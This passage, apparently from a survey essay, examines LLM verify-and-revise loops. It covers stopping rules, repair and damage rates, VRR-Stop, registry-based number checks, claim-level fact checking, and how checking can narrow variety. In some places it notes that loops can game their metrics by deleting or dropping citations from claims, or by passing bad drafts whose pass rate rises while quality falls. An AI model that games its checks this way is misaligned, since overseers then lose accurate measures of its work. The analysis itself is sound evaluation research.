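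*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies the five-pass rule to proofs. The loop gives up on a solution if serious errors keep turning up, and it can report that it found no solution. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. The same models had scored between 21.4 and 38.1 percent when they picked the best of 32 solutions. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's error rates or test the loop without the five-pass rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

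### Stopping when the draft settles

A loop that stops only when nothing changes may never end. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that edits shrink quickly at first and then level off above zero. It suggests stopping once the change stays below a small threshold for several rounds. That rule can still fail if it measures changes in wording. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised a set of instructions, and about 30 percent of the distinct words were new each time. The length stayed about the same, and the rewording had no measurable effect on behavior.

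Comparing the meanings of successive drafts avoids some of this trouble. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) represented each draft's meaning as a list of numbers and ended the loop when the distance between one draft's list and the next stayed small for two rounds. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, this method used 38 percent fewer tokens than running all six rounds and scored about the same on quality.

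But returning the first draft saved 86 percent of the tokens and scored at least as well. The rule saved tokens mostly by skipping revisions that did no good. In one case, the loop expanded a 16-word answer to a yes-or-no question to 162 words in four rounds. One small model did all the writing, criticizing and judging, so a stronger one might have made better use of the extra rounds.

Shrivastava also picked the highest-scoring round after each run had finished. This raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any practical stopping rule did. Some of that gain must be luck, because Shrivastava used the same noisy scores to pick the round and to measure the improvement. In another test, the judge scored every round during the loop, which stopped when quality no longer rose. This more than doubled the cost of the six-round loop and brought no benefit.

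*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops its loop when successive drafts are more than 0.90 similar and the score has changed by less than one point. Requiring both conditions makes it less likely that one chance result ends the loop early. The loop stops after three rounds even if the conditions aren't met.

### Weighing another round against its cost

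Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat stopping as a choice between the value of the current draft and the expected value of going on. If x is the draft's score, w is what a perfect score is worth, c is the cost of a round and x′ is the next score, the value of being at round k is

V(k, x) = max{ wx, −c + E[V(k + 1, x′)] }

The loop stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. If improvements shrink as the score rises, this means stopping once the score reaches a threshold.

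They fitted this to three inexpensive models that each revised code for 50 tasks over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added about the same cost, between a quarter of a cent and one cent. The resulting rules were more cost-efficient than those from earlier work. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction, where editors' scores rose only slowly after the third round.

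The coding loop always kept the best version so far, so its score could not fall. This was fairly safe because the score came from running the code and measuring its time and memory. It is less safe with a model judge, which may overrate the version it picks.

Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara (2026), in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, describe a system that answers questions about company filings and returns its highest-scoring answer if none passes. They claim that more retries can never produce a worse answer, but this is true only if "worse" means a lower score from the judge. The system also lowers the passing score with each attempt, from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.3, so an answer that failed on the first try could pass unchanged on the third.

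### Why "repeat until it passes" needs a cap

If a rule-based checker rejects a draft and the writer keeps returning the same text, the loop never ends. If the checker's verdicts vary, the loop does end, but possibly because a bad draft passed by chance. A bad draft with an independent 10 percent chance of passing each check has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 checks, even if it never improves.

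The right cap depends on how often a round succeeds. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a loop with a formal proof checker and estimates that it takes about 4/δ steps on average, where δ is the chance that a step reduces the error. But the average is a poor cap because many runs need more rounds. If each round has a 25 percent chance of producing a passing draft, the average is four rounds, but 32 percent of runs need more, and covering 95 percent of runs takes 11. These figures hold only if the chance stays the same from round to round, which it doesn't when a writer gets stuck.

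Models differ greatly in how well they correct their own errors. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of using software tools under many constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its errors after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 percent. A cap on revision rounds that suits one model may be far too low for another.

A capped loop also needs a rule for drafts that never pass. It can discard them, send them to a person, or return one with a notice that it failed. Returning the last version without comment is a bad default because revision can make a draft worse. In Samanta and colleagues' loops, even runs that ended because the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step had turned 51.3 percent of the right answers wrong and corrected only 2.0 percent of the wrong ones.

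The results should also include the number of drafts that never passed, which readers need to compare loops. An error rate like Ishay and Lee's covers only approved answers, so a loop could improve it just by approving fewer of them.

### What repeated revision does to a batch of drafts

Suppose a share Q of a batch is good and the loop revises every draft. A good draft stays good with probability 1 − β, where β is the damage rate, and a bad draft becomes good with probability α, the repair rate. After one round, the share of good drafts is

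Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − Q)α = Qβ. This gives the fixed point

Q* = α / (α + β)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the fixed point is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. After one round, a batch that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66, and one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.84. Batches keep getting closer to 0.75 every round, whatever their starting point.

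A checker changes this because the loop revises only the drafts that fail. The chance that a round damages a good draft falls from β to gβ, since the checker has to reject it wrongly first. The chance that a round repairs a bad draft falls from α to (1 − f)α, since the checker has to notice that it is bad. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the fixed point rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.01) = 0.96. The table shows the percentage of good drafts if the loop checks every draft again in each round:

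| Round | Revise all, start at 60 | Revise all, start at 90 | Revise failures, start at 60 | Revise failures, start at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 75.8 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
| Limit | 75.0 | 75.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from not revising drafts that are already good. A loop that stops the first time a draft passes the check does somewhat worse than the last two columns show, because a bad draft that passes by mistake is never revised again. With the same rates and no cap, it would go from 60 percent to 81 percent, or from 90 percent to 95 percent.

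### Testing the formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, developed this recursion into a theory of self-critique. They call 1 − β the confidence level and α the critique score. If both stay constant, the accuracy after t rounds is

Q(t) = Q* − (1 − α − β)ᵗ (Q* − Q(0))

The final accuracy therefore depends only on the two rates, not on the starting accuracy. The loop also settles faster when α + β is closer to 1. If an outside checker prevents any right answer from becoming wrong, β is effectively zero and accuracy climbs toward 100 percent.

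They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few rounds for eight models on eight sets of problems. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy over five rounds. In another test, they gave Llama 3 8B starting answers that were anywhere from 0 to 100 percent correct, and accuracy always ended up at about the same level, so revision can lower the accuracy of a set of answers that starts out fully correct.

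The tests mostly used short answers, and the prompt just repeated the question, so the rates may not stay constant in other settings. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions. On the open-ended ones, the first rounds corrected many errors, but later rounds turned more and more right answers into wrong ones. Prose is open-ended too, so a damage rate measured in the first round may underestimate the rate in the fifth.

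### VRR-Stop

A rule based on these rates has to estimate whether a particular draft is good. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, do this with a method called VRR-Stop. It uses four rates: the checker's f and g, and the writer's α and β. A model judge votes on the same draft several times, and the method turns the votes into a belief b, the probability that the draft is good. If the probability was p before the vote and s of m votes are passes, then

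b = p(1 − g)ˢgᵐ⁻ˢ / [ p(1 − g)ˢgᵐ⁻ˢ + (1 − p)fˢ(1 − f)ᵐ⁻ˢ ]

Suppose a draft has a prior probability p = 0.6 of being good, and each vote passes a bad draft with probability f = 0.2 and fails a good one with probability g = 0.1. If two of three votes are passes, the estimated probability b that the draft is good rises to about 0.79. Another revision would fix a bad draft with probability α and spoil a good one with probability β, so it would change the chance of a good draft by (1 − b)α − bβ. This change is positive only when b is below α / (α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.75, so the loop stops. If only one of the three votes had been a pass, b would have been about 0.10 and the loop would have revised the draft.

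The formula treats the votes as independent, so a judge that makes the same mistake eight times would produce a confident but wrong belief. Repeated votes from a rule-based checker add no information, so its f and g have to come from labeled examples. Estimating α and β also takes labeled examples. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 pairs of drafts from before and after a revision.

### How the pass rate can rise while quality falls

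The share of drafts that pass is

A = f + (1 − f − g)Q

If the checker is better than chance and its error rates stay constant, the pass rate rises and falls with the share of good drafts. But revision can change the error rates, for instance by making bad drafts more convincing, and the pass rate can then rise while the share of good drafts falls. Suppose the share of good drafts falls from 75 to 60 percent while the share of bad drafts that the checker accepts rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the checker rejects 10 percent of good drafts throughout. The pass rate then rises from 72.5 to 78 percent, so someone watching only the pass rate would keep the loop running.

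In one test problem, for example, the first answer, $75, was right but got only four of eight votes. The revision changed it to $40, which was wrong but got six votes.

### The stress test

That revision went wrong because the researchers had altered the problem. In this deliberately harsh stress test, the reviser received a version with changed numbers or conditions (here "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes"), while the judge received the original. Few real loops corrupt the task between drafts, although a bad summary of the conversation could have a similar effect.

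The table gives the percentage of right answers to school mathematics problems. Fixed revision means five rounds for every answer:

| Model and setting | No revision | Fixed revision | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B, corrupted copy | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
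| Llama 3 8B, corrupted copy | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

On the corrupted problems, VRR-Stop beat fixed revision by 60.6 points with Qwen and used 0.72 rounds on average. But it beat no revision by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it mostly just avoided the damage done by fixed revision. In the ordinary setting, simply revising five times worked best.

VRR-Stop failed with Llama because the judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones (1 − f − g was only 0.03). The estimate of g was far too low, so the belief was wrong too. VRR-Guard is the fallback for such cases. It keeps the current draft unless a new one gets at least five more votes than the current draft, out of eight. A draft with four or more votes can't be replaced, which explains why the results stay so close to those for no revision.

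The margin matters most when the judge is poor. With Llama, returning whichever version had the most votes scored 45 points lower than VRR-Guard. In the other settings, this simpler rule scored between 8 points lower and 4 points higher.

VRR-Stop also looks only one round ahead and assumes that the rates stay the same. In the ordinary setting, Qwen's repair rate fell from about 42 percent in the first round to 3 percent in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. Using the first-round rates, the recursion predicts that about 94 percent of answers will be right after five rounds, but the loop reached 87.5 percent. In another test, accuracy rose to 87 percent in two rounds and then collapsed when the researchers began corrupting the problem. Final accuracy with VRR-Stop was 69 percent.

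### When most first drafts are already right

The fixed point also explains why Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy on the reading questions in Zhang's tests. It started with 89.3 percent of its answers right, above the fixed point of 86.5 percent given by its repair and damage rates (which the study calls recovery and harm rates). OLMo-3.1-32B repaired a smaller share of its errors, 20.7 percent, but damaged only 1.4 percent of its right answers. Its fixed point was about 94 percent, and its accuracy rose 1.7 points from 85.8 percent.

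A model that writes good first drafts therefore needs a very low damage rate for revision to help. If 95 percent of first drafts are good, revising every draft helps only if the repair rate α is more than 19 times the damage rate β. With α at 30 percent, β would have to stay below about 1.6 percent. If 99 percent of first drafts are good, α must be more than 99 times β.

The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of those of a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often came from setting the problem up wrongly. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors and DeepSeek 20 percent. The comparison covers very few models, but it suggests that α can fall as the writer gets stronger, which is when it needs to be high.

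Revision can help a weak model even when it spoils many right answers. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because so few of its first answers were right. The wording of the revision prompt also affects the result. Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer did more.

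Zhang also trained a classifier to predict from the first answer whether revising it would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only the answers the classifier picked raised it to 86.0 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while revising only the answers the classifier picked produced none of that gain. These results are exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on examples separate from its training data.

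To measure the two rates for longer prose, people would have to judge drafts before and after one revision. The sample must be large if the writer is strong. If 95 percent of first drafts are good, 200 drafts contain only about ten bad ones, which is too few for a useful estimate of the repair rate.

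## Does checked revision make text more accurate?

A text's factual accuracy is the share of its claims that are true or that a source supports. A text can pass its check and still be inaccurate, as the Korvin biography did with its claim about the tannery.

A real rise in accuracy can hide a loss of true claims. Suppose a text makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and the loop deletes every claim that the checker rejects. If the checker passes 20 percent of the false claims and rejects 10 percent of the true ones, 72 true claims and 4 false ones remain. Accuracy rises from 80 to about 95 percent, but the text loses eight true claims. If the same checker then grades the result, it accepts all 76 remaining claims again, so the measured accuracy is 100 percent. A fair test therefore needs a different grader and a count of the true claims that remain.

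Measured accuracy also depends on how the grader splits the text into claims. "Born in Velm in 1911" can count as one claim or two, so a comparison is fair only if the grader splits the original and the revision the same way.

### Numbers and references checked against records

The most dependable source for a checker is a record that the writer cannot change. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, runs computer experiments and writes papers about the results. (A different Liu led the study of many unreliable rounds.) As the experiments run, a program stores every result in a registry, including averages, standard deviations and the values from individual runs. The writing model receives tables already filled in from the registry, which it can read but not edit.

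After the model writes a draft, the program extracts every number and looks for it among the results for the same experimental condition. Limiting the search to one condition guards against the most common fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, a number that was real but attached to the wrong thing. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder rather than correcting it.

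The system looks up references in several databases. It searches by the publication's permanent identifier first, then by title, then by preprint number, and finally in a general index of papers. A language model then labels each reference verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the system removes the hallucinated ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without these checks on ten machine-learning topics, taking the best of three runs on each. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Three papers were accepted with the checks and five without them, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. The audit found no such values in the papers written with the checks. This is good evidence that the registry keeps invented numbers out, though the test covered only ten topics. The study doesn't report what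 share of the numbers was wrong in either version, so we don't know how much accuracy improved.

Removing the registry probably also removed the finished tables from the writer's prompt, so some of the benefit may have come from giving the writer the right numbers at the start rather than from checking the text afterward.

The system also avoids errors by not writing a paper when its experiments produce no usable results. In a separate experiment with 70 runs and varying amounts of human guidance, 13 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage, where this rule applies. Stopping is probably the right response, but a comparison of only finished papers would not count it.

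A paper can also be useless even though every number in it is real. One experiment compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform when there is little data. A fault made it report a bias of exactly zero for all eight. The paper passed the check because the zeros were in the registry, even though the results could not be used to compare the methods. Another program had warned that the results were identical, but the run continued.

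There is no separate test of the reference check, but an audit of 20 papers found a few empty citation marks where the system had removed a reference and kept the sentence that relied on it. Removing a false reference makes the bibliography more accurate but leaves the claim without a source.

Nam and colleagues' clinical system stops at any stage where a check fails. Its 21 small programs check for problems such as patient counts that don't add up or a cited work missing from the bibliography. To test them, the researchers planted 27 defects in copies of manuscripts and other files, one at a time. The programs caught all 27, while a language model with one general reviewing prompt caught 11.

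Most of that gap has little to do with facts. Fourteen of the defects concerned style conventions or analysis code, and the model caught two of those. Of the seven that concerned citations, arithmetic or the scope of a conclusion, the programs caught all and the model caught four. The developers also wrote the programs with these kinds of defects in mind, so the perfect score shows that the programs work as designed but is weak evidence of how many naturally occurring errors they would catch.

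The researchers also traced the 136 numbers in three manuscripts that the system had produced. Of these, 74 exactly matched a value in the result tables, 48 were rounded or derived from one, and 14 had no match, though they may still be right. No one produced the same manuscripts without the checks, so these figures can't show whether the checks made the text more accurate.

The evidence on references is weaker still. The three manuscripts had placeholders instead of real references, and Nam and colleagues did not run their planned tests with an invented identifier and a wrong list of authors because the tests need a live database. The papers on both systems describe reference lookup in detail, but neither measures how many false references it removes or how many real ones it wrongly rejects. Neither paper describes a check that matches quotations to their sources.

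### Claims checked one at a time

Most claims in ordinary prose can't be checked against a registry, because the evidence is prose too. The usual approach goes back to RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022. RARR searches for evidence on the claims in a finished text and edits the unsupported ones with as few changes as possible. In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced soon afterward, the model writes questions that test its own draft, answers them separately and revises the draft to fit the answers. This is closer to self-critique than RARR is, because the answers come from the model that wrote the draft.

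Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, extended RARR with more sources and more judges. Their loop works like this:

1. One model, Qwen-Plus, lists up to ten claims in a summary.
2. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the news article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results.
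3. Two other models each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. If the average for any claim is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites only the words at fault, and the loop repeats for up to three rounds.

The test used 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful to the article and 57 had a small planted error, such as a changed name, date or quantity. The loop left all 43 faithful summaries alone, which is a strength given how much damage revision can do. But it fixed very little. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 overall, and from 67 to 69 on the altered summaries. Qwen-Plus did both the rewriting and the scoring. A separate model estimated that the altered summaries' likelihood of contradicting the correct version fell only from 72 to 69 percent.

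When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the loop made no edits. The averaging rule may be part of the reason. If one judge gives a claim a 0.9 and the other gives it a 0, the average is 0.45 and the claim passes. Averaging the scores of two cautious judges can protect good text, but it will also let through errors that only one of them spotted.

Three people with training in journalism or information science saw a larger improvement in the 50 summaries they rated, with average factual reliability rising from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This gain is hard to explain because the loop left most summaries unchanged word for word, so all of it would have to come from large improvements to a few. Xie and Ni also report a much lower factuality score, 60, for RARR with a web search, but they took that figure from another study. Their own uncorrected summaries scored 81, so either RARR makes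 text much less factual or, more likely, the two studies scored differently.

The loop in *RH-RAG* shows clearer gains. The writer was a small open model working with books, financial reports and court cases, and the test compared the full system with one that had no checker. The table gives two automatic measures of how well the text agrees with its sources:

| Documents | SUMMAC, no checker | SUMMAC, with checker | AlignScore, no checker | AlignScore, with checker |
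|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 41.7 | 47.6 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Financial | 42.8 | 48.7 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Legal | 41.4 | 47.5 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

The gains are consistent, but SUMMAC and the checker both use a model that estimates whether one passage follows from another. Revision could therefore raise SUMMAC by producing sentences that such models score highly, without making the text more accurate. AlignScore, a somewhat more independent measure, also rose. No person checked the claims against the documents.

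Using a stronger model worked about as well as adding the checker. GPT-4o, with retrieved passages but no checking loop, scored 49.1 and 79.1 on the literary documents, slightly above the small model with its checker. On the financial documents the two were nearly equal. The loop is still useful to people who can't send private documents to an outside company, and the system is meant for them.

When the researcher raised the required share of supported claims from 80 to 90 percent, the checker rejected valid claims in the legal texts because their wording differed from the retrieved passages. The extra revisions sometimes made the prose worse without making it more accurate.

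### Simulated patients

The largest measured improvement is in *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026). The system simulates patients who forget dates, ramble or use everyday words for their symptoms, so that researchers can test medical AI on realistic conversations. But a model told to sound confused may also invent an illness.

After each reply, a checking model lists the medical claims. The system then searches an index of medical terms for the five closest entries to each claim. The entries include facts such as what a drug treats, and the index marks those in this patient's record. If the patient takes a drug for high blood pressure, "my blood pressure pill" passes, but "my diabetes pill" fails unless the record supports it. After a failure, the writer gets up to two more attempts, with an error report that lists what the record contains. If both fail, the patient gives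 a safe reply such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?"

| Version | Invented content | Realism, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Check by prompt alone | 17.8% | 4.11 |
| Full check with the medical index | 6.7% | 4.05 |

Revision removed almost three quarters of the invented content and made the text only slightly less realistic, which seems worthwhile. The study is unclear about whether its percentages are of replies or of whole conversations, but this doesn't affect the comparison between versions.

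The grading is also better than in the two previous studies. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and checked the replies, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded 2,100 conversations. A physician and a nurse rated 300 of those conversations, and their ratings for invented content closely matched Claude's.

Mansouri and colleagues also tested the checker on 200 claims that the two clinicians had labeled. It missed 8 of 79 invented claims and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 supported ones, so f was about 10 percent and g about 4 percent. Missing a tenth of the inventions would have reduced the original 24.2 percent to about 2.4 percent, but 6.7 percent remained. Repeated attempts may explain some of the difference. Only 23 percent of the rejected claims were fixed on the first retry, and the checker can miss an invention in each new reply.

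A patient simulation is an easy case for this kind of repair. If the record lists no diabetes pill, the simulated patient should stop mentioning one, and the conversation is no worse for it. But people read biographies and research summaries for information, so removing a claim makes those texts less useful.

### Corrected, deleted or blurred

The first Korvin draft dated her book to 1948 instead of 1947. A reviser could correct the year, delete the sentence or write that the book appeared "in the late forties". All three changes satisfy the rule on years, but only the correction gives the reader the right date. For the tannery, the best a reviser can do is delete the claimed cause, because the table has no correct cause to replace it with.

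The reviser in *RH-RAG* has instructions to correct, replace or remove unsupported statements, and to remove or weaken a claim when the evidence is insufficient. Any of these changes can raise the two agreement scores, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better information.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured what repair removes. The agent in this study was a model with 4 billion parameters running on a laptop. It searched about a thousand research papers and wrote short reports with citations on 63 questions, each taken from a real paper. Chaganti measured the share of cited claims that the cited source supported, and the share of relevant papers that the report cited. A paper counted as relevant if the authors of the original paper had cited it. The last column multiplies the two shares:

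| Version | Cited claims with support | Relevant papers cited | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 68.9% | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Weak claims given other citations | 67.2% | 27.5% | 0.185 |

Every repair made the cited claims much more reliable, but the reports cited 22 to 31 percent fewer of the relevant papers. Rewriting did about as well as plain deletion, so most of the gain in support probably came from removing weak claims. Different programs guided and graded the repairs, which makes these figures more credible than those for the news summaries.

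Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the first draft on the combined measure. The table shows small gains for all three repairs, but the study's significance tests don't cover these comparisons. The combined measure also gives equal weight to losses of breadth and support, so someone who would accept a shorter report to avoid errors would choose repair on these numbers.

These scores leave out a lot of text. In a related test with longer reports, more than half of the sentences had no citation and were not counted in the measure of support. A loop that checks only cited claims could therefore improve its score by dropping a citation and keeping the claim.

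Making a claim vaguer can be a sensible compromise when there isn't enough evidence for the specific version. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, had models split their answers into single claims and give a confidence level for each. For an uncertain claim, the model wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the system kept the most specific one whose confidence was still above a set level. For example, if confidence is too low for the claim that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, the answer could still give the month or the year.

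To measure what this loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows the possibilities. "Born in London" rules out more people than "born in England", so it carries more information. Coverage is then

coverage = information in the revised text / information in the original text

This makes it possible to compare methods at the same level of detail. Across five models and two sets of factual questions, making claims vaguer gave a better balance of accuracy and information than seven other methods, including deletion and Chain-of-Verification. Its error rate, averaged over different levels of coverage, was up to 35.6 percent lower than that of deletion.

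The method uses no outside evidence while revising, so its results are limited by how well the model can judge its own knowledge. A loop with the right source should do better because it can correct the claim. If a loop makes claims vaguer, a measure of coverage will show it, but a plain accuracy score won't, because it counts "in the twentieth century" and "in 1947" as equally correct.

### Giving the writer the evidence first

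Kamoi and colleagues' requirement that the first draft be a fair comparison applies to any loop that retrieves evidence, because the model might have done as well if it had been given that evidence from the start.

Chaganti ran a related test, changing how much of each source the writer saw before it wrote anything. In the longer reports, the share of cited claims that had support rose from 44.6 percent with 400 characters per source to 58.1 percent with 1,500. A second grading model found a similar rise, from 43.8 to 60.7 percent. The share of relevant papers cited hardly changed, from 40.3 to 39.6 percent, so the gain did not come from leaving things out.

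Repair reached a higher level of support, 66 to 69 percent, but the two results can't be compared directly because the repaired reports were shorter and their writer had seen only 400 characters per source. Nobody repaired the drafts written with 1,500 characters per source, so it is unknown whether repair would add much once the writer has read more.

Even with the reading increased to 1,500 characters, about 42 percent of the cited claims lacked support. The search had found only 43 percent of the relevant papers, and the writer already cited most of those. A reviser using the same search results could therefore add few relevant papers, however good its checker was.

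The same question remains open for the other two loops with clear gains. In *RH-RAG*, the writer gets a handful of passages for a whole section, while the checker retrieves five for every claim and searches again for claims that fail. The version without a checker never received that extra evidence, so the evidence itself may account for some of the improvement attributed to checking.

The description of the patient simulation is inconsistent about what the writer sees. In one passage the writer receives the patient's record without the diagnosis, but in another only the checker sees the symptoms, medications and other entries. If the writer never saw the record, it had to guess, and the error report then gave it facts that could have been in the first prompt. The drop from 24.2 to 6.7 percent would still be real, but including those facts in the first prompt might have achieved much of it.

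### What a decisive experiment would compare

No study here separates the effect of checking from the effects of extra evidence, extra computation and deletion. An experiment that did would use one writer and one set of sources, and produce several versions of each text:

- a single draft by a writer that has all the evidence the loop could retrieve
- the best of several such drafts, chosen by the checker, with as much computation as the loop uses
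- the single draft with every rejected claim deleted
- the single draft after the full loop of checking and rewriting

Comparing the loop's output with a well-informed draft would show whether the loop improves on that draft. Comparing it with new drafts that use the same amount of computation would show whether redrafting works better, and comparing it with a draft edited only by deletion would show whether rewriting adds anything.

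The graders should be people who have the sources but don't know which version they are reading. They would count the true and false claims, including those in sentences without citations, and the important facts that are missing. The test should use the writer's own errors, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find. It would also help to record whether the loop corrected each rejected claim, made it vaguer, deleted it or left it wrong, and how many true claims the loop damaged.

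Graders would need to check about 1,350 independent claims per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 93 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is about 34 texts with 40 claims each. Errors in the same text often have a common cause, such as a misread source, so a real experiment would probably need more texts.

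## Does checking make texts more alike?

A loop can make each text more accurate while making the collection less varied. It can reduce variety in wording without reducing variety in content, or the reverse. For example, a thousand biographies could describe different lives in nearly the same sentences, or they could vary in wording but leave out everyone who had an unusual career.

Some sameness is desirable. Twenty biographies of Edda Korvin should all date her book to 1947. But a person who asks several times for a metaphor about time probably wants several ideas. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that models kept using rivers.

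### Measuring variety

To measure variety of content, a designer sorts the texts into kinds, such as biographies of people with and without a university degree. Coverage is the share of the original kinds that still occur among the accepted texts. It misses a kind that shrinks without vanishing. Total variation distance catches this:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the share of kind x in the original batch, and Q(x) is its share among the accepted texts. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no kinds in common. If the share of people without a degree falls from 10 to 2 percent, the share of people with one rises from 90 to 98 percent, and the distance is ½(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08.

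A program can measure variety in wording by counting distinct word sequences. "She was born in Velm" and "He was born in Velm" contain eight two-word sequences in total, of which five are distinct, a ratio of 0.625. The ratio falls as a collection grows because common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs collections of equal length.

Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The average distance between the lists measures how much the texts differ. Embeddings depend on content as well as wording, so this distance reflects wording alone only when all the texts report the same facts.

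Shared vocabulary and embedding distance only partly match what readers notice. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether the replies in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered. Across all the pairs, a measure of shared vocabulary had a correlation of about 0.65 with the majority verdict, and embedding distance about 0.8. Model judges that were told which differences mattered for each kind of task reached 0.9 or more, though with only 15 pairs per kind of task.

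### How a check filters out unusual cases

Suppose a share P(x) of the drafts are of kind x, and a draft of that kind passes with probability a(x). The share of all drafts that are of kind x and also pass is P(x)a(x). Dividing by the total for all kinds gives the mix among the accepted texts:

Q(x) = P(x)a(x) / Σ P(y)a(y)

The mix stays the same only if every kind passes equally often, whether that rate is high or low. A strict check that passes 5 percent of every kind keeps the proportions the same, while a lenient one that passes 99 percent of one kind and 60 percent of another distorts them.

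Suppose a batch of 1,000 biographies of scientists includes 100 about people without a degree. The model writing them may invent a degree, because scientists usually have one, so these drafts fail the check more often. If the pass rate is 0.82 for typical cases and 0.18 for unusual ones, 738 typical biographies and 18 unusual ones pass, and the unusual share falls from 10 percent of the batch to 2.4 percent of the accepted text. With pass rates of 0.99 and 0.88, 891 and 88 pass, and the unusual share is 9.0 percent. Even with the lower pass rates, about three quarters of all drafts pass, so the overall pass rate gives little warning of the problem.

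Generating more drafts doesn't help if each one is about a new person. Even if the designer continues until 1,000 biographies have passed, only about 24 will be about people without a degree. Retrying with the same person does help, because with enough attempts the chance of at least one pass approaches 1 for easy and hard cases alike.

The pass rate for unusual cases can also be low because the checker wrongly rejects accurate drafts about them. More attempts would then mostly rewrite text that was already right. When the checker wrongly accepts a draft, the loss is less visible. If a biography of someone without a degree invents one and passes, the records still list it as an unusual case, but its readers see a typical one.

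### CausalSynth

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a loop that retries the same case. Their system, CausalSynth (misprinted as *CasualSynth* in the paper's title), produces artificial records such as clinical notes. A program first draws the facts of each case from a causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and random noise. The language model never chooses the facts, so the cases start out in the intended proportions.

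The writer receives the facts as a numbered list of values that the text must contain. It writes a checklist and then the text. A checker extracts the values from the text and compares them with the list. If they differ, the system discards the text, keeps the facts, and requests a new text, identifying the specific mismatch. For example, it may report that the note has "No fever" where the facts require a temperature of 39°C. The system allows ten attempts and logs every case that never passes.

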